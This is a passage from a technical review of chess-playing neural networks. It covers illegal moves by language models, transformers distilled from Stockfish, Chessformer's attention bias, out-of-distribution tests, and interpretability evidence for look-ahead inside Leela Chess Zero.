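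The comparison doesn't establish this, because the second dataset is also 244 times smaller. The model trained on it read 25 billion characters, or about 457,000 per position, so it must have seen each position thousands of times and may have memorised them. It did generalise to unseen positions, although these were still Lichess puzzles. A more direct test of memorisation would be to alter the positions, for example by moving one piece so that the memorised answer becomes illegal, but Tang did not do this.

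### Legal play by general-purpose language models

General-purpose language models also struggle to keep track of the board over long sequences. Harang and colleagues found this in *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) by asking models to work out positions and comparing the legal moves in each predicted position with those in the true one.

Figures for recent models come from a weaker source. *ChessBench* (2026), a document on a York University website, lists Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as its author and summarises a public leaderboard. It gives neither the prompts nor the number of games. The leaderboard's "coherence" score multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal move. In July 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, GPT-5.5 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.810 and Claude Fable 5 0.764. Since the share of legal moves can't exceed 1, at most 8.5% of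 GPT-5.4's games and 23.6% of Claude Fable 5's contained an illegal move.

The document also reports that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%, and concludes that the model's main problem is working out which moves are legal. But even with the list, 27% of its answers were illegal, so some of the errors must have another cause, perhaps the answer format or a failure to follow instructions.

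Results also depend on how a test asks for moves. *LLM Chess* (2025) opens a new conversation for every move and prompts the model over several turns, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of a test that accepts only one answer. In 2024, the programmer Simon Willison described experiments by the blogger Dynomight in which GPT-4o played better when it repeated all the earlier moves before choosing its own. This suggests that the model could recover more of the position than it normally used, although playing better doesn't necessarily mean making fewer illegal moves.

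Strong play does not guarantee legal play either. *Debunking the Chessboard* estimated an older model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, at about 1750 Elo but found illegal moves in 16% of its games. Soon after GPT-5's release, Acher reported in *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess* that a simple four-move sequence led both versions to play an illegal move.

### An unused board or many partial rules

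A model with a decodable board may still play illegal moves for two broad reasons. It may have a general board representation but sometimes fail to use it. Or it may have many partial rules that give the same results as a full board representation in ordinary games, which would also let a probe recover the board from them.

Karvonen's and Davis's edits suggest that the model uses its internal board, since changing the board also changes which moves the model plays. The kinds of illegal move that models make also support this. Balogh and Jelasity found that two kinds of error were always among the most common. One is trying to move a piece that can't move, for instance because it is blocked or because moving it would leave the king in check, and the other includes jumping over pieces and castling illegally. A model can make these errors even when its internal board has every piece in the right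 place. Only moving from an empty square or moving an opponent's piece clearly implies that the board is wrong.

The effect of random openings suggests that the models learn partial rules rather than a general method for applying the rules of chess, which should work just as well in strange positions. The type of error also depends on the training games. Standard models trained on the large human and engine datasets make most of their errors with pawn moves, while models trained on random games make most of theirs with king moves.

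In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) explain why it can be hard to tell that a model has learned only some of the rules. Two different states may allow the same next moves and differ only later. For example, a king that has moved and returned to its starting square can never castle, but this doesn't affect the legal moves until the squares between king and rook are empty. The models they studied did well on existing tests, but metrics designed to detect such differences showed that their world models were much less coherent than they had seemed.

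The two explanations can also be combined. A model may track the pieces with a fairly general method but use partial rules to decide which moves are legal. That would explain why editing the board changes the model's moves, and why a model with an accurate board might still move a pinned knight.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by reaching the same position through different move orders. For the invented game, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 d6 4.Bb5 Nf6 5.O-O Be7 6.d5 is another order that leads to the same position. If the model plays Nb8 after both orders, it probably goes wrong in choosing a move from the position. If it plays Nb8 after only one, the earlier moves matter. Patching middle-layer activations from the run without the error into the run with it could then show whether a faulty board is responsible. Balogh and Jelasity have released their models and code, so others could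 run this test.

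## A transformer trained to match Stockfish without searching

Karvonen puts the best Chess-GPT model at a rating of about 1500, far below any strong engine. A transformer plays much better if it receives the board directly and learns from an engine's scores instead of people's moves. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes such networks, trained at Google DeepMind to reproduce Stockfish's judgement of a move without searching. The results show roughly how much skill an account of a network's internal computation has to explain.

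### Turning Stockfish's scores into training targets

The researchers took 10 million Lichess games from February 2023 and removed duplicate positions, which left about 530 million. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and took the equivalent of about 24 years of continuous computing. They released the data as ChessBench, which is unrelated to the leaderboard summary of the same name.

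Stockfish gives scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted these to a winning percentage:

win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, three pawns 75% and ten pawns 97.5%. A forced checkmate counts as 100%, however many moves it takes.

To predict this percentage, the network gives a probability P to each of 128 equal bins covering the range from 0% to 100%. The target q is a narrow bell curve around the true value. For a one-pawn advantage, q puts about 49% of its weight on the correct bin, 28% on the bin above and 18% on the bin below. Training reduces −Σ q ln P, which penalizes the network less for putting probability on bins near the correct one than on distant bins.

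Ruoss's group compared three kinds of network. An action-value network receives a position and one legal move, and predicts the score of that move. A program runs it once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest expected score. A state-value network receives only a position, so the program runs it on the position after each legal move and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off. A behavioural-cloning network predicts Stockfish's top move directly.

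Only the behavioural-cloning network chooses a move in a single forward pass. The state-value player in effect searches one move ahead outside the network. The action-value network never receives the position after the move, so it has to compute the move's consequences internally, but choosing a move still takes many passes.

In a test with small networks trained on a million games, the action-value version solved 83.3% of puzzles, the state-value version 77.5% and the behavioural-cloning version 65.7%. The action-value network had about 30 times as much data, because each position supplies one score per legal move. When all three trained on 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value networks played equally well, and behavioural cloning was about 250 Elo points weaker. The researchers' main explanation is that a label giving only the best move contains no information about how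 good the alternatives were.

The action-value network relies on the program to supply the legal moves. If it chose from all 1,968 moves in its vocabulary, its choice would be legal in only 0.5% of test positions, because training never adjusted its scores for illegal moves. A network can therefore rank legal moves very well without learning to reject illegal ones. By contrast, the behavioural-cloning network chose a legal move 99.5% of the time.

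### Playing strength and puzzle accuracy

The researchers trained action-value networks of three sizes on the full dataset and compared them with other programs. The tournament ratings come from 400 games between each pair, with the scale set so that the largest network's rating is 2299, its Lichess rating against bots.

| Player | Tournament rating | Lichess rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
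|---|---|---|---|
| 9M parameters | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| 136M parameters | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5% |
| 270M parameters | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | – | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | – | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 2620 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% |

Leela's policy matches the largest network in tournament play and uses only one forward pass per move. It appears to be the same network that Jenner's group examined for look-ahead, although Ruoss's group calls it convolutional and Jenner's group calls it a transformer.

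The 10,000 puzzles have difficulty ratings from 399 to 2867, and a player must find every move of the solution to solve one. Stockfish did best at every level of difficulty, followed by Leela and AlphaZero with search, and then the 270M network, which nearly matched AlphaZero. The network evaluates each position from scratch, so it can solve a long puzzle without storing a plan, as long as it scores the moves well at every step.

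Puzzle accuracy is an imperfect guide to playing strength. Leela's policy solves about as many puzzles as the 9M network but is 267 Elo points stronger. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports a similar split in a newer Leela network that was given further training. The version given further training only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains but lost roughly 260 Elo points. Longer combinations also remain difficult for a single forward pass. Before the further training, the network solved 93.9% of a general set of 100,000 puzzles but only 77% of those that required checkmate in four.

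More data helped networks of every size. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, improving on the training positions but not on new ones. The overfitting disappeared with 100,000 games. Variety also helped, since a small network's puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9% when common positions recurred in training as often as they do in real games.

### A rating of 2895 against people

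The largest network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against people and 2299 in 228 games, nearly all against bots.

Ruoss's group offers several possible reasons for the gap of almost 600 points. People usually resign in hopeless positions, while bots play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win. Few people on Lichess play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also punish tactical mistakes more reliably. When the network lost to a bot, it was usually because of a single tactical blunder, according to strong players who reviewed the games for the researchers.

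In one of these games, the network made a mistake by capturing a pawn with its bishop (21...Bxh3). White refuted the capture immediately with 22.g4, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened a line to it from White's queen on f3. White took the bishop on the next move.

The researchers describe the rating of 2895 as grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues think this label goes beyond the evidence, because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. They say the only reported games against people outside Lichess are five against one player rated above 2100. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Leela's BT4 network won all five using one forward pass per move.

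### Repetition and aimless play in won positions

A chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times. Ruoss's networks receive the current position and a count of moves since the last capture or pawn move, but no earlier positions. A count below eight rules out a third occurrence. At higher counts one is possible, but the networks can't reliably detect it, and more training wouldn't help because the input lacks the necessary information. The researchers added a check outside the network that scores a move as 50% if it would immediately cause a third occurrence. The network still can't steer away from a repetition several moves ahead.

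The other failure comes from the training target. In a game against a person, the 9M network could have forced checkmate in three moves with Nh6+ but played Nd6+, which forces it in five. Both moves have a target of 100%, so training did not favor the faster one. On the next turn the network may switch to a different winning plan, and a long series of such switches can end in a draw or a loss. A network might compute the length of a checkmate internally while calculating its score, but the score would not reveal it.

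To prevent aimless play, the researchers used Stockfish to choose among the network's top five moves when all five scored above 99% and Stockfish also evaluated them as winning. The network's 2895 rating therefore includes some help from Stockfish in finishing games.

### Why the network does not match its teacher

In the tournament, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move rated 412 Elo points above the largest network, which means the network would score about 9% against the program it learned from. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation (a complete transfer of the search's skill into the network) is still out of reach. They don't know whether larger networks would be enough or whether the design has to change.

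The ratings give mixed evidence on whether larger networks would keep improving. In the tournament, growing from 9M to 136M parameters added 234 points and growing to 270M added only 40, which suggests diminishing returns. Against bots, however, the same two steps added 102 and 143 points. Giving Stockfish more time to evaluate the training moves didn't improve the small network's puzzle accuracy, which was 84.0% with 50 milliseconds per move and 83.3% with half a second.

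An exact match is also impossible because Stockfish's scores depend partly on the order in which it evaluated the moves in a position, and the network is never given that order. The researchers did not clear Stockfish's memory after it scored each move, so its scores for later moves benefited from its work on earlier ones.

### Chessformer's attention to board geometry

Leela's developers have since made single-pass play both stronger and cheaper by changing how a transformer represents the board. An attention head scores how much square i should draw on information from square j by multiplying a query vector q from the first with a key vector k from the second. Squares that matter to each other in chess can be far apart, like the two ends of a diagonal, so the network also needs information about geometry. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, supplied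 it with learned vectors for pairs of squares. The 2026 version of Chessformer, by Monroe and colleagues, adds a term that depends on the position:

attention score = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + bᵢⱼ(position)

Here d is the length of the vectors. To compute b, the network compresses the whole board into a short vector and uses it to mix a set of learned 64 × 64 templates, a method called Geometric Attention Bias. In one position, the ordinary term for a white rook on c1 highlights important pieces, and b highlights squares a rook's move away. Together they direct attention to a pinned black knight on c5. In another head, b covers many kinds of movement early in the game and mainly king moves near the end.

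The network's output also reflects the board's geometry. The network scores a move by combining a vector for the square the piece leaves with one for the square it reaches, so researchers can trace the score to those two squares.

Monroe's group tested the bias by training small networks that differed mainly in how they encode position. Networks using the new method were 83 Elo points stronger than those using a learned vector for each square, and 43 points stronger than those using a bias based only on the distance and direction between squares. A version of the new method with about 60% of the computation matched the simplest encoding.

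The full network, with 191 million parameters, reached a rating of 2374 in a single pass, compared with 2299 for Ruoss's largest network on the same scale. It needed 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, while Ruoss's needed about 427 billion. When it evaluated every legal move, its rating rose to 2466. These gains come only partly from the design, because the network also learned from Leela's searches rather than Stockfish's scores and received the previous seven positions. Monroe's group attributes part of the older network's inefficiency to rotary embeddings, a position encoding borrowed from language models, but Ruoss's paper describes using learned encodings.

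The new design also helps when Leela searches, adding 105 to 112 Elo points over an earlier convolutional network of similar size. Versions of Leela that use the new design have beaten Stockfish in computer tournaments.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve Leela's released Chessformer by having it play itself without search. About two thousand training steps raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. The correct move was the original network's second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed.

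### Extra queens, shuffled pieces and Horde

If a network has learned general principles, it should handle positions unlike those in its training data. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests this. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár removed from ChessBench every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens, and trained a 270M-parameter behavioural-cloning network on the rest. They measured how often the network's move was legal and how often it matched Stockfish's first choice.

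| Test positions | Legal | Matches Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Games with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Kings, 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's knowledge of the rules transfers well to puzzles with promoted pieces. All its illegal moves there involved a pinned piece, and it made them in only four of the 342 positions with a pinned piece.

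The network's judgement transfers less well, although the last column exaggerates the problem in positions where many moves are about equally good. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, so good opening moves should depend on the arrangement. The network advanced its d-pawn or c-pawn two squares in 72% of the 959 starting positions, whereas Stockfish did so in 28%. This preference seems to come from ordinary openings.

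Results from full games support this reading. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960. The Lichess rating of Ruoss's 9M network fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues report nearly equal Lichess ratings for their network, 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960, but these come from separate pools of players and so aren't directly comparable. The Chess960 rating is also doubtful because the network scored 30% against opponents who averaged 2041, which would normally imply a rating near 1890.

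The network also played Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. It came last in its tournament, with 45 wins in 250 games as Black and 31 in 250 as White. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total for both colours.) Capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess too, so the slightly better result as Black doesn't show that the network adapted to the new goal.

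### Different scores for equivalent positions

An earlier paper, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), found inconsistencies in a much stronger player, Leela with 400 search steps per position. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing about the game. But on a scale from −1 to +1, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

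Swapping the two players' positions caused a change above 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases, probably because Leela's input always shows the board from the side of the player to move. Jenner and colleagues note that the network doesn't have to learn this symmetry. Nothing in the input makes a rotated board look the same, however, and pawnless positions are too rare in play for training to enforce rotational symmetry.

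Leela's evaluation should also stay about the same after it plays the move it recommends. In one position from a master game, Black's estimated chance of winning dropped from 68% to zero after Leela's choice, Re8, which allowed a checkmate. Searching eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Stockfish was also inconsistent, so finding inconsistencies doesn't show that a program relies on a neural network, let alone that it lacks look-ahead.

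### Look-ahead or good heuristics

Memory alone can't explain play at this level. Only 14.7% of Ruoss's test positions and 1.33% of the puzzle positions also occur in the training data. Looking up the answer for the most similar stored position would fail too, because a small change to a position can change the best move. In an example from Monroe and Chalmers, Black can trap a white rook on b3 by playing b4, and their network gives this move a probability of 37%. Without White's pawn on b2, the trap no longer works and the probability falls to 5%.

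Some of the skill looks like pattern recognition. Monroe and Chalmers describe a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Stockfish still gave the stronger side a seven-pawn advantage after searching 11 billion positions, while their network put the chance of a draw at 76%. A network could also recognise a checkmate in four from familiar arrangements of pieces around the king, although finding one looks more like calculation.

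Ruoss's group varied the number of layers while keeping the parameter count constant, because a network might search one step per layer. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. Extra layers would help a network look ahead, but they would also help it combine simple heuristics into better ones.

Researchers can't distinguish look-ahead from good heuristics by studying a network's moves alone. They have to examine its activations. Jenner's group did this with Leela and found evidence that it represents future moves.

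## Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

A network might represent future moves, use them to choose its present move (look-ahead), or compare several lines of play before choosing (internal search). Each claim needs its own evidence, because a probe can recover a future move that has no effect on the network's choice, and a network could follow one line of play without considering any other.

Jenner and colleagues tested whether a network from Leela Chess Zero represents future moves and uses them. They chose positions with one clearly best line, so their published experiments can't show whether the network compares lines. Diogo Cruz later examined that question in the same network. In both studies, "Leela" means the network without its external search.

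### How Leela scores a move

Leela has 109 million parameters and 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads. Each of the 64 squares has its own token, with a residual stream of 768 numbers. For each square, the input includes the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, so the network doesn't have to learn the board's geometry from scratch. As in Monroe's Chessformer, a term computed from the whole board adjusts how much one square attends to another.

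Like Chessformer, Leela scores a move by combining a vector a for the source square, where the piece starts, with a vector b for the target square, where it lands. Two small networks compute these vectors from the final activations on each square, and a move from square i to square j gets the score

score(i → j) = aᵢ · bⱼ

A softmax over the legal moves turns the network's move scores into probabilities. The score of a rook move from d4 to h4 depends only on the final activations on d4 and h4. Jenner's group guessed that earlier layers might store future moves in a similar way, on the squares where pieces start or land.

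Leela's policy learned from the results of Monte Carlo tree searches, as AlphaZero's did, except that an earlier network had guided the searches.

The original network also receives the seven previous positions. A believable history is hard to invent for an altered position, so Jenner's group trained the network further until it behaved the same with or without a history. They used this version, which was as strong as the original, in all their experiments.

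### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

The paper illustrates its method with one puzzle. Black's king is on h8 behind a pawn on h7, and White has a rook on d4 and a knight that can reach g6. White sacrifices the knight with check (Ng6). Black's only reply is to take it with the pawn (hxg6), which opens the h-file, and White's rook checkmates on h4. The target square is g6 for the first two moves and h4 for the third.

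Many puzzles don't require look-ahead. A network could learn to play a knight fork, for example, just from the arrangement of the pieces. To find harder cases, the researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions last at least three moves and tested Little Demon 2, a small Leela network with only 390,000 parameters, on them. They discarded every puzzle in which the network gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning player's moves.

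They also required Leela to give each of those moves a probability of at least 50% in the relevant position. Finally, the small network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one obvious continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

### Patching the square of a future move

To find a corrupted position for each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square.

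They kept a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the small network's log odds for it fell by no more than 0.2. This excluded obvious changes, such as placing an enemy pawn so that it attacks the square where the piece lands. They also rejected changes that greatly improved the player's position, because these often just create a better move elsewhere. Of the remaining candidates, they picked the one that changed the small network's policy least.

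In the example, the corrupted position differs on h6. Rh4 is checkmate only if h6 is empty, so the change must have put a piece or pawn there, blocking the rook's line to the king. The knight sacrifice therefore no longer leads to mate.

The researchers then patched activations from the corrupted position into the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time. In the early layers, patching h6 necessarily had the largest effect, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, g6 predictably mattered most, because the score of Ng6 depends directly on that square. In the middle layers, however, h4 mattered most, and this is where the rook would land two moves later.

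The same pattern appeared across the dataset. Patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Apart from the corrupted square and the first move's target, patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

If Ng6 started with a probability of 50%, a fall of 1.88 in its log odds would multiply its odds by e^(−1.88), or about 0.153, and lower its probability to 0.153 / 1.153 ≈ 13%. A fall of 0.55 would lower it to about 37%.

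The choice of corruptions partly explains why the third move matters so much. A change that ruins a combination without affecting the small network's preferences will often do so by spoiling a later move. But much of the information about h6 passes through h4, even though it could have gone straight to g6. This suggests that Leela computes something about a rook on h4 and uses the result to judge Ng6.

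Patching the second move's target square had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. The researchers suggest that the opponent's reply may be too obvious to matter, or that losing information about it doesn't lower Leela's rating of the first move. If Leela didn't account for hxg6, for instance, it might rate Ng6 just as highly. They also don't know why future moves seem to affect activations on their target squares much more than on their source squares.

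### An attention head that links h4 to g6

If Leela computes the consequences of Rh4 at the h4 square, that information has to reach the g6 square before it can affect the score of Ng6. To find out how it gets there, Jenner's group patched the output of one attention head at a time. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

An attention head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that determine how much information each square receives from every other square. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", although everything happens within one forward pass.

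They then set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero instead had a much smaller effect. Leela has about 1.5 million attention weights, so a single one would probably not matter this much unless it carried something specific that the network needed.

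In most puzzles, though, removing this weight had a smaller effect. Other heads may carry the same information, or Leela may choose those moves in another way.

In a second experiment, the researchers examined how Leela might work out what a piece would do after a future move. They inspected attention patterns and found 22 heads that roughly follow a knight's moves, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. These "piece movement heads" make up 78 of the network's 360 heads. Before a rook has moved to h4, a rook head could pass information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack from there.

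To test this, the researchers blocked information flowing from the third move's target square to every square except the moving piece's source square, and only in heads for that type of piece. In the example, the rook heads could still link h4 to d4, so Leela could represent the move Rh4, but they could not carry information from h4 to the king's square.

This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other pieces, or to a random square, had little effect. (The researchers used only puzzles whose solutions continue after the third move, so the example, which ends with Rh4, illustrates the method but was not part of this test.)

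For a rook move, this experiment removes 63 weights in each of 29 heads. The random-square control removes a similar number, so the size of the intervention alone doesn't explain the result. But the removed weights may also carry simpler facts about the current position, such as whether an enemy piece attacks h4.

Together with the patching results, these experiments are good evidence that Leela uses information about future moves in many of the selected puzzles. They identify some of the components involved but not the whole procedure. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* follows finer-grained pathways between sparse features.

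### Predicting the third move from the activations

The interventions show that the third move's target square matters, but not that the network explicitly encodes which move comes third. Jenner's group trained a probe to test this. They gave it the target of the first move, t₁, and asked it to find the target of the third, t₃:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [(U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c]

Here h_y is the vector of activations on square y, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each vector from 768 numbers to 32. The constant c is the same for every square, so it doesn't affect the result. The formula is bilinear, meaning it multiplies information from two squares together. Attention heads compare squares in almost the same way, and the researchers based the probe's design on one of them, L12H12.

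In the example, the probe compares the activations on g6 with those on each of the 64 squares, and its prediction is correct if h4 gets the highest score. A second probe of the same kind then predicts the third move's source square, d4, from the activations on h4.

The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the probe predicted the third move's target square correctly in 92% of the test puzzles. Its accuracy was 15% on a network of the same design with random parameters. Guessing evenly among 64 squares would give 1.6%, so the untrained network helps a little, probably because it preserves information about where the pieces are.

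The 92% figure shows that the third move is easy to predict from the trained network's activations, but not that the network has already chosen that move. A well-trained network might represent which squares a rook can reach and where the king is weak, and the probe could combine such facts into a prediction. Applying the probe to a weaker trained network that can't solve the puzzles would be a useful extra control.

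In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the probe would be hard to interpret without the other experiments. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often worsened Leela's play, but so did other changes. The case that Leela uses future moves therefore depends on patching and ablation rather than the probe.

### The fifth and seventh moves

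Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined moves further ahead and grouped the puzzles by the squares their moves land on. Within each puzzle, the squares are numbered from 1 in the order they first appear. The knight sacrifice belongs to group 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on h4.

This grouping shows how much Leela's behaviour depends on the position. The table compares three groups of puzzles with five moves.

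| Group | What happens in moves 3 to 5 | Effect of patching the fifth move's target |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that made the third move, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Very weak |

The effect of patching the third move's target square follows the same order, largest in group 112, smaller in 123, and smallest in 122. L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move's target to the first move's target in some groups, especially 11223. Cruz concludes that Leela probably uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances. There are exceptions, such as group 12334, where L12H12 doesn't behave as this hypothesis predicts.

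To test the seventh move, Cruz collected about 2,200 longer puzzles. The probe's accuracy was low but somewhat better than on a random network, and patching had a small effect in most groups. Cruz describes this as information "up to seven moves ahead". The count includes the current move, so the seventh move comes six moves later and is the player's fourth. The seventh move seems to be close to the limit of what Leela represents in these puzzles.

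The head L12H12 matters most in group 112, while L11H10 and L11H13 have the largest effects in group 111, where all three moves land on the same square. No single head stands out in groups 122 and 123. L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17 matters more when it does not. The knight sacrifice is in group 112 and ends in mate, so it is one of the most favourable cases for finding look-ahead through L12H12.

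In group 12345, Cruz's probes also identified the target squares of the opponent's moves (the second and fourth) with high accuracy, although patching those squares had little direct effect. Leela evidently has information about the opponent's replies, but these experiments don't show that it uses this information to choose a move.

### Two lines at once

To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz searched more than four million Lichess puzzles for positions with two plausible lines and found only 609. For a puzzle to qualify, Leela had to assign at least 30% probability to each first move and high probability to the next two moves in each line. Cruz excluded checkmates, because Leela seems to process them differently, and required the player's moves to land on different squares in the two lines.

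Patching the target square of either line's third move often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Information about the later moves of both lines therefore affects the choice between them.

This result does not require Leela to compare the lines internally. Move probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering the score of B's first move raises the probability of A's. Suppose the two moves each have a probability of 48% and all other moves share the remaining 4%. If patching lowers the score of B's move by 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the probability of A's move rises to 69%, an increase of about 0.9 in log odds. Cruz found that L12H12 seems to process the two lines separately, with little information passing between them. The comparison might therefore happen only at the output, where the softmax converts the scores of all legal moves into probabilities.

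That would still be a simple form of search if Leela scored each first move by working out what follows. But the experiment used a small, unusual set of positions in which Leela was already divided between two moves, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group. It doesn't show that Leela normally generates several lines, evaluates where they lead and rejects the worse ones.

Jenner described a related, unpublished test to Filan. In a few puzzles, either of two first moves led to checkmate. When the researchers interfered with one of these moves, Leela still evaluated the position as winning. When they interfered with both, the evaluation fell by more than the two separate effects combined. We would expect this if Leela treats either route to mate as sufficient. The researchers had no easy way to find many such puzzles, so they never ran the test systematically.

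The claim that Leela compares lines therefore has some support, but much less than the claim that it uses future moves.

### What selecting solved puzzles does to the results

In the later version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues explain that they kept only puzzles Leela solves because researchers then know which continuation to look for. When Leela fails a puzzle, it may be representing any of many wrong lines.

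Selecting puzzles this way is sensible for finding out whether Leela ever looks ahead, and it doesn't undermine the comparison between squares, because the squares come from the same puzzles. The researchers set their thresholds by looking at puzzles, without using the interpretability results. But because the puzzles were selected, the effects can't be used to estimate how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary chess.

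The probe's 92% accuracy applies only to puzzles where Leela gives the correct third move at least a 50% probability when it reaches that position, so the sample contains no cases in which Leela plans the wrong continuation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong and found similar patterns, although the probe's best accuracy fell to 79%.

The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the first two moves have the same target square, so the second move captures the piece that just moved. Effects are weaker in the other puzzles, where the L12H12 weight linking the third move's target to the first move's target matters less than the head's other 4,095 weights combined.

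To illustrate how this could affect an average, suppose patching reduces the log odds by 2.0 when the first two moves share a target square and by 1.3 when they don't. The average for the selected puzzles would be 0.83 × 2.0 + 0.17 × 1.3 = 1.88. With the original proportions, it would be 0.47 × 2.0 + 0.53 × 1.3 = 1.63. This adjustment doesn't account for the easier puzzles that the small network can solve, where look-ahead may matter less.

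Jenner's blog post about the paper supports this caution. Before the group removed the easier puzzles, its results were noisy and many effects were small. Jenner also writes that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. He told Filan that even some of the selected puzzles show almost no effect.

Leela might also look ahead in some of the easier puzzles that the filter removed, where the small network finds the same move without look-ahead. The study establishes that look-ahead occurs, but not how common it is.

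### Look-ahead or multi-move patterns

A commenter on Jenner's post proposed that Leela recognises patterns that span several moves. It might first learn that Ng6 is often good when the king is on h8, White controls g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4.

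A network that had learned this pattern would also need information about h4, so patching that square would affect its move. The commenter therefore argued that Jenner's experiments can't distinguish a multi-move pattern from look-ahead, even in principle. The two would differ in unfamiliar positions. If the training data had never included a bishop that blocks this mate, a network relying on the pattern would miss the defence, while one that worked through the moves could find it by combining its general knowledge of bishop moves and checks.

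Jenner doesn't think there is a sharp boundary between simple pattern recognition and a fully general algorithm, and places Leela somewhere between the two. A network might recognise the tactic only on these exact squares, or also recognise its mirror image on the other side of the board. It might also respond to other pieces sacrificed on g6, or to rook checkmates in general. Jenner thinks the attention-head results are evidence against a separate rule for every tactic, because the same heads seem to help in a wide range of positions.

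Cruz's results give this view some further support, since the same head seems to carry information about the third, fifth and seventh moves. But Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether Leela is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

The commenter later tested Leela on composed chess problems, which are usually designed to make the first move hard to guess. In the 1,895 problems with only one winning move, Leela chose that move slightly more than half the time. If Leela had found the checkmates by calculation, longer ones should have been harder to find, and its predicted chance of winning should have been high whenever it found the solution.

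Neither happened. Leela did better on longer mates than on shorter ones. Its predicted chance of winning was about 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% in those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the average prediction fell to zero, even in problems where Leela chose the winning move. The commenter conceded that Leela might occasionally look ahead, but concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of its skill.

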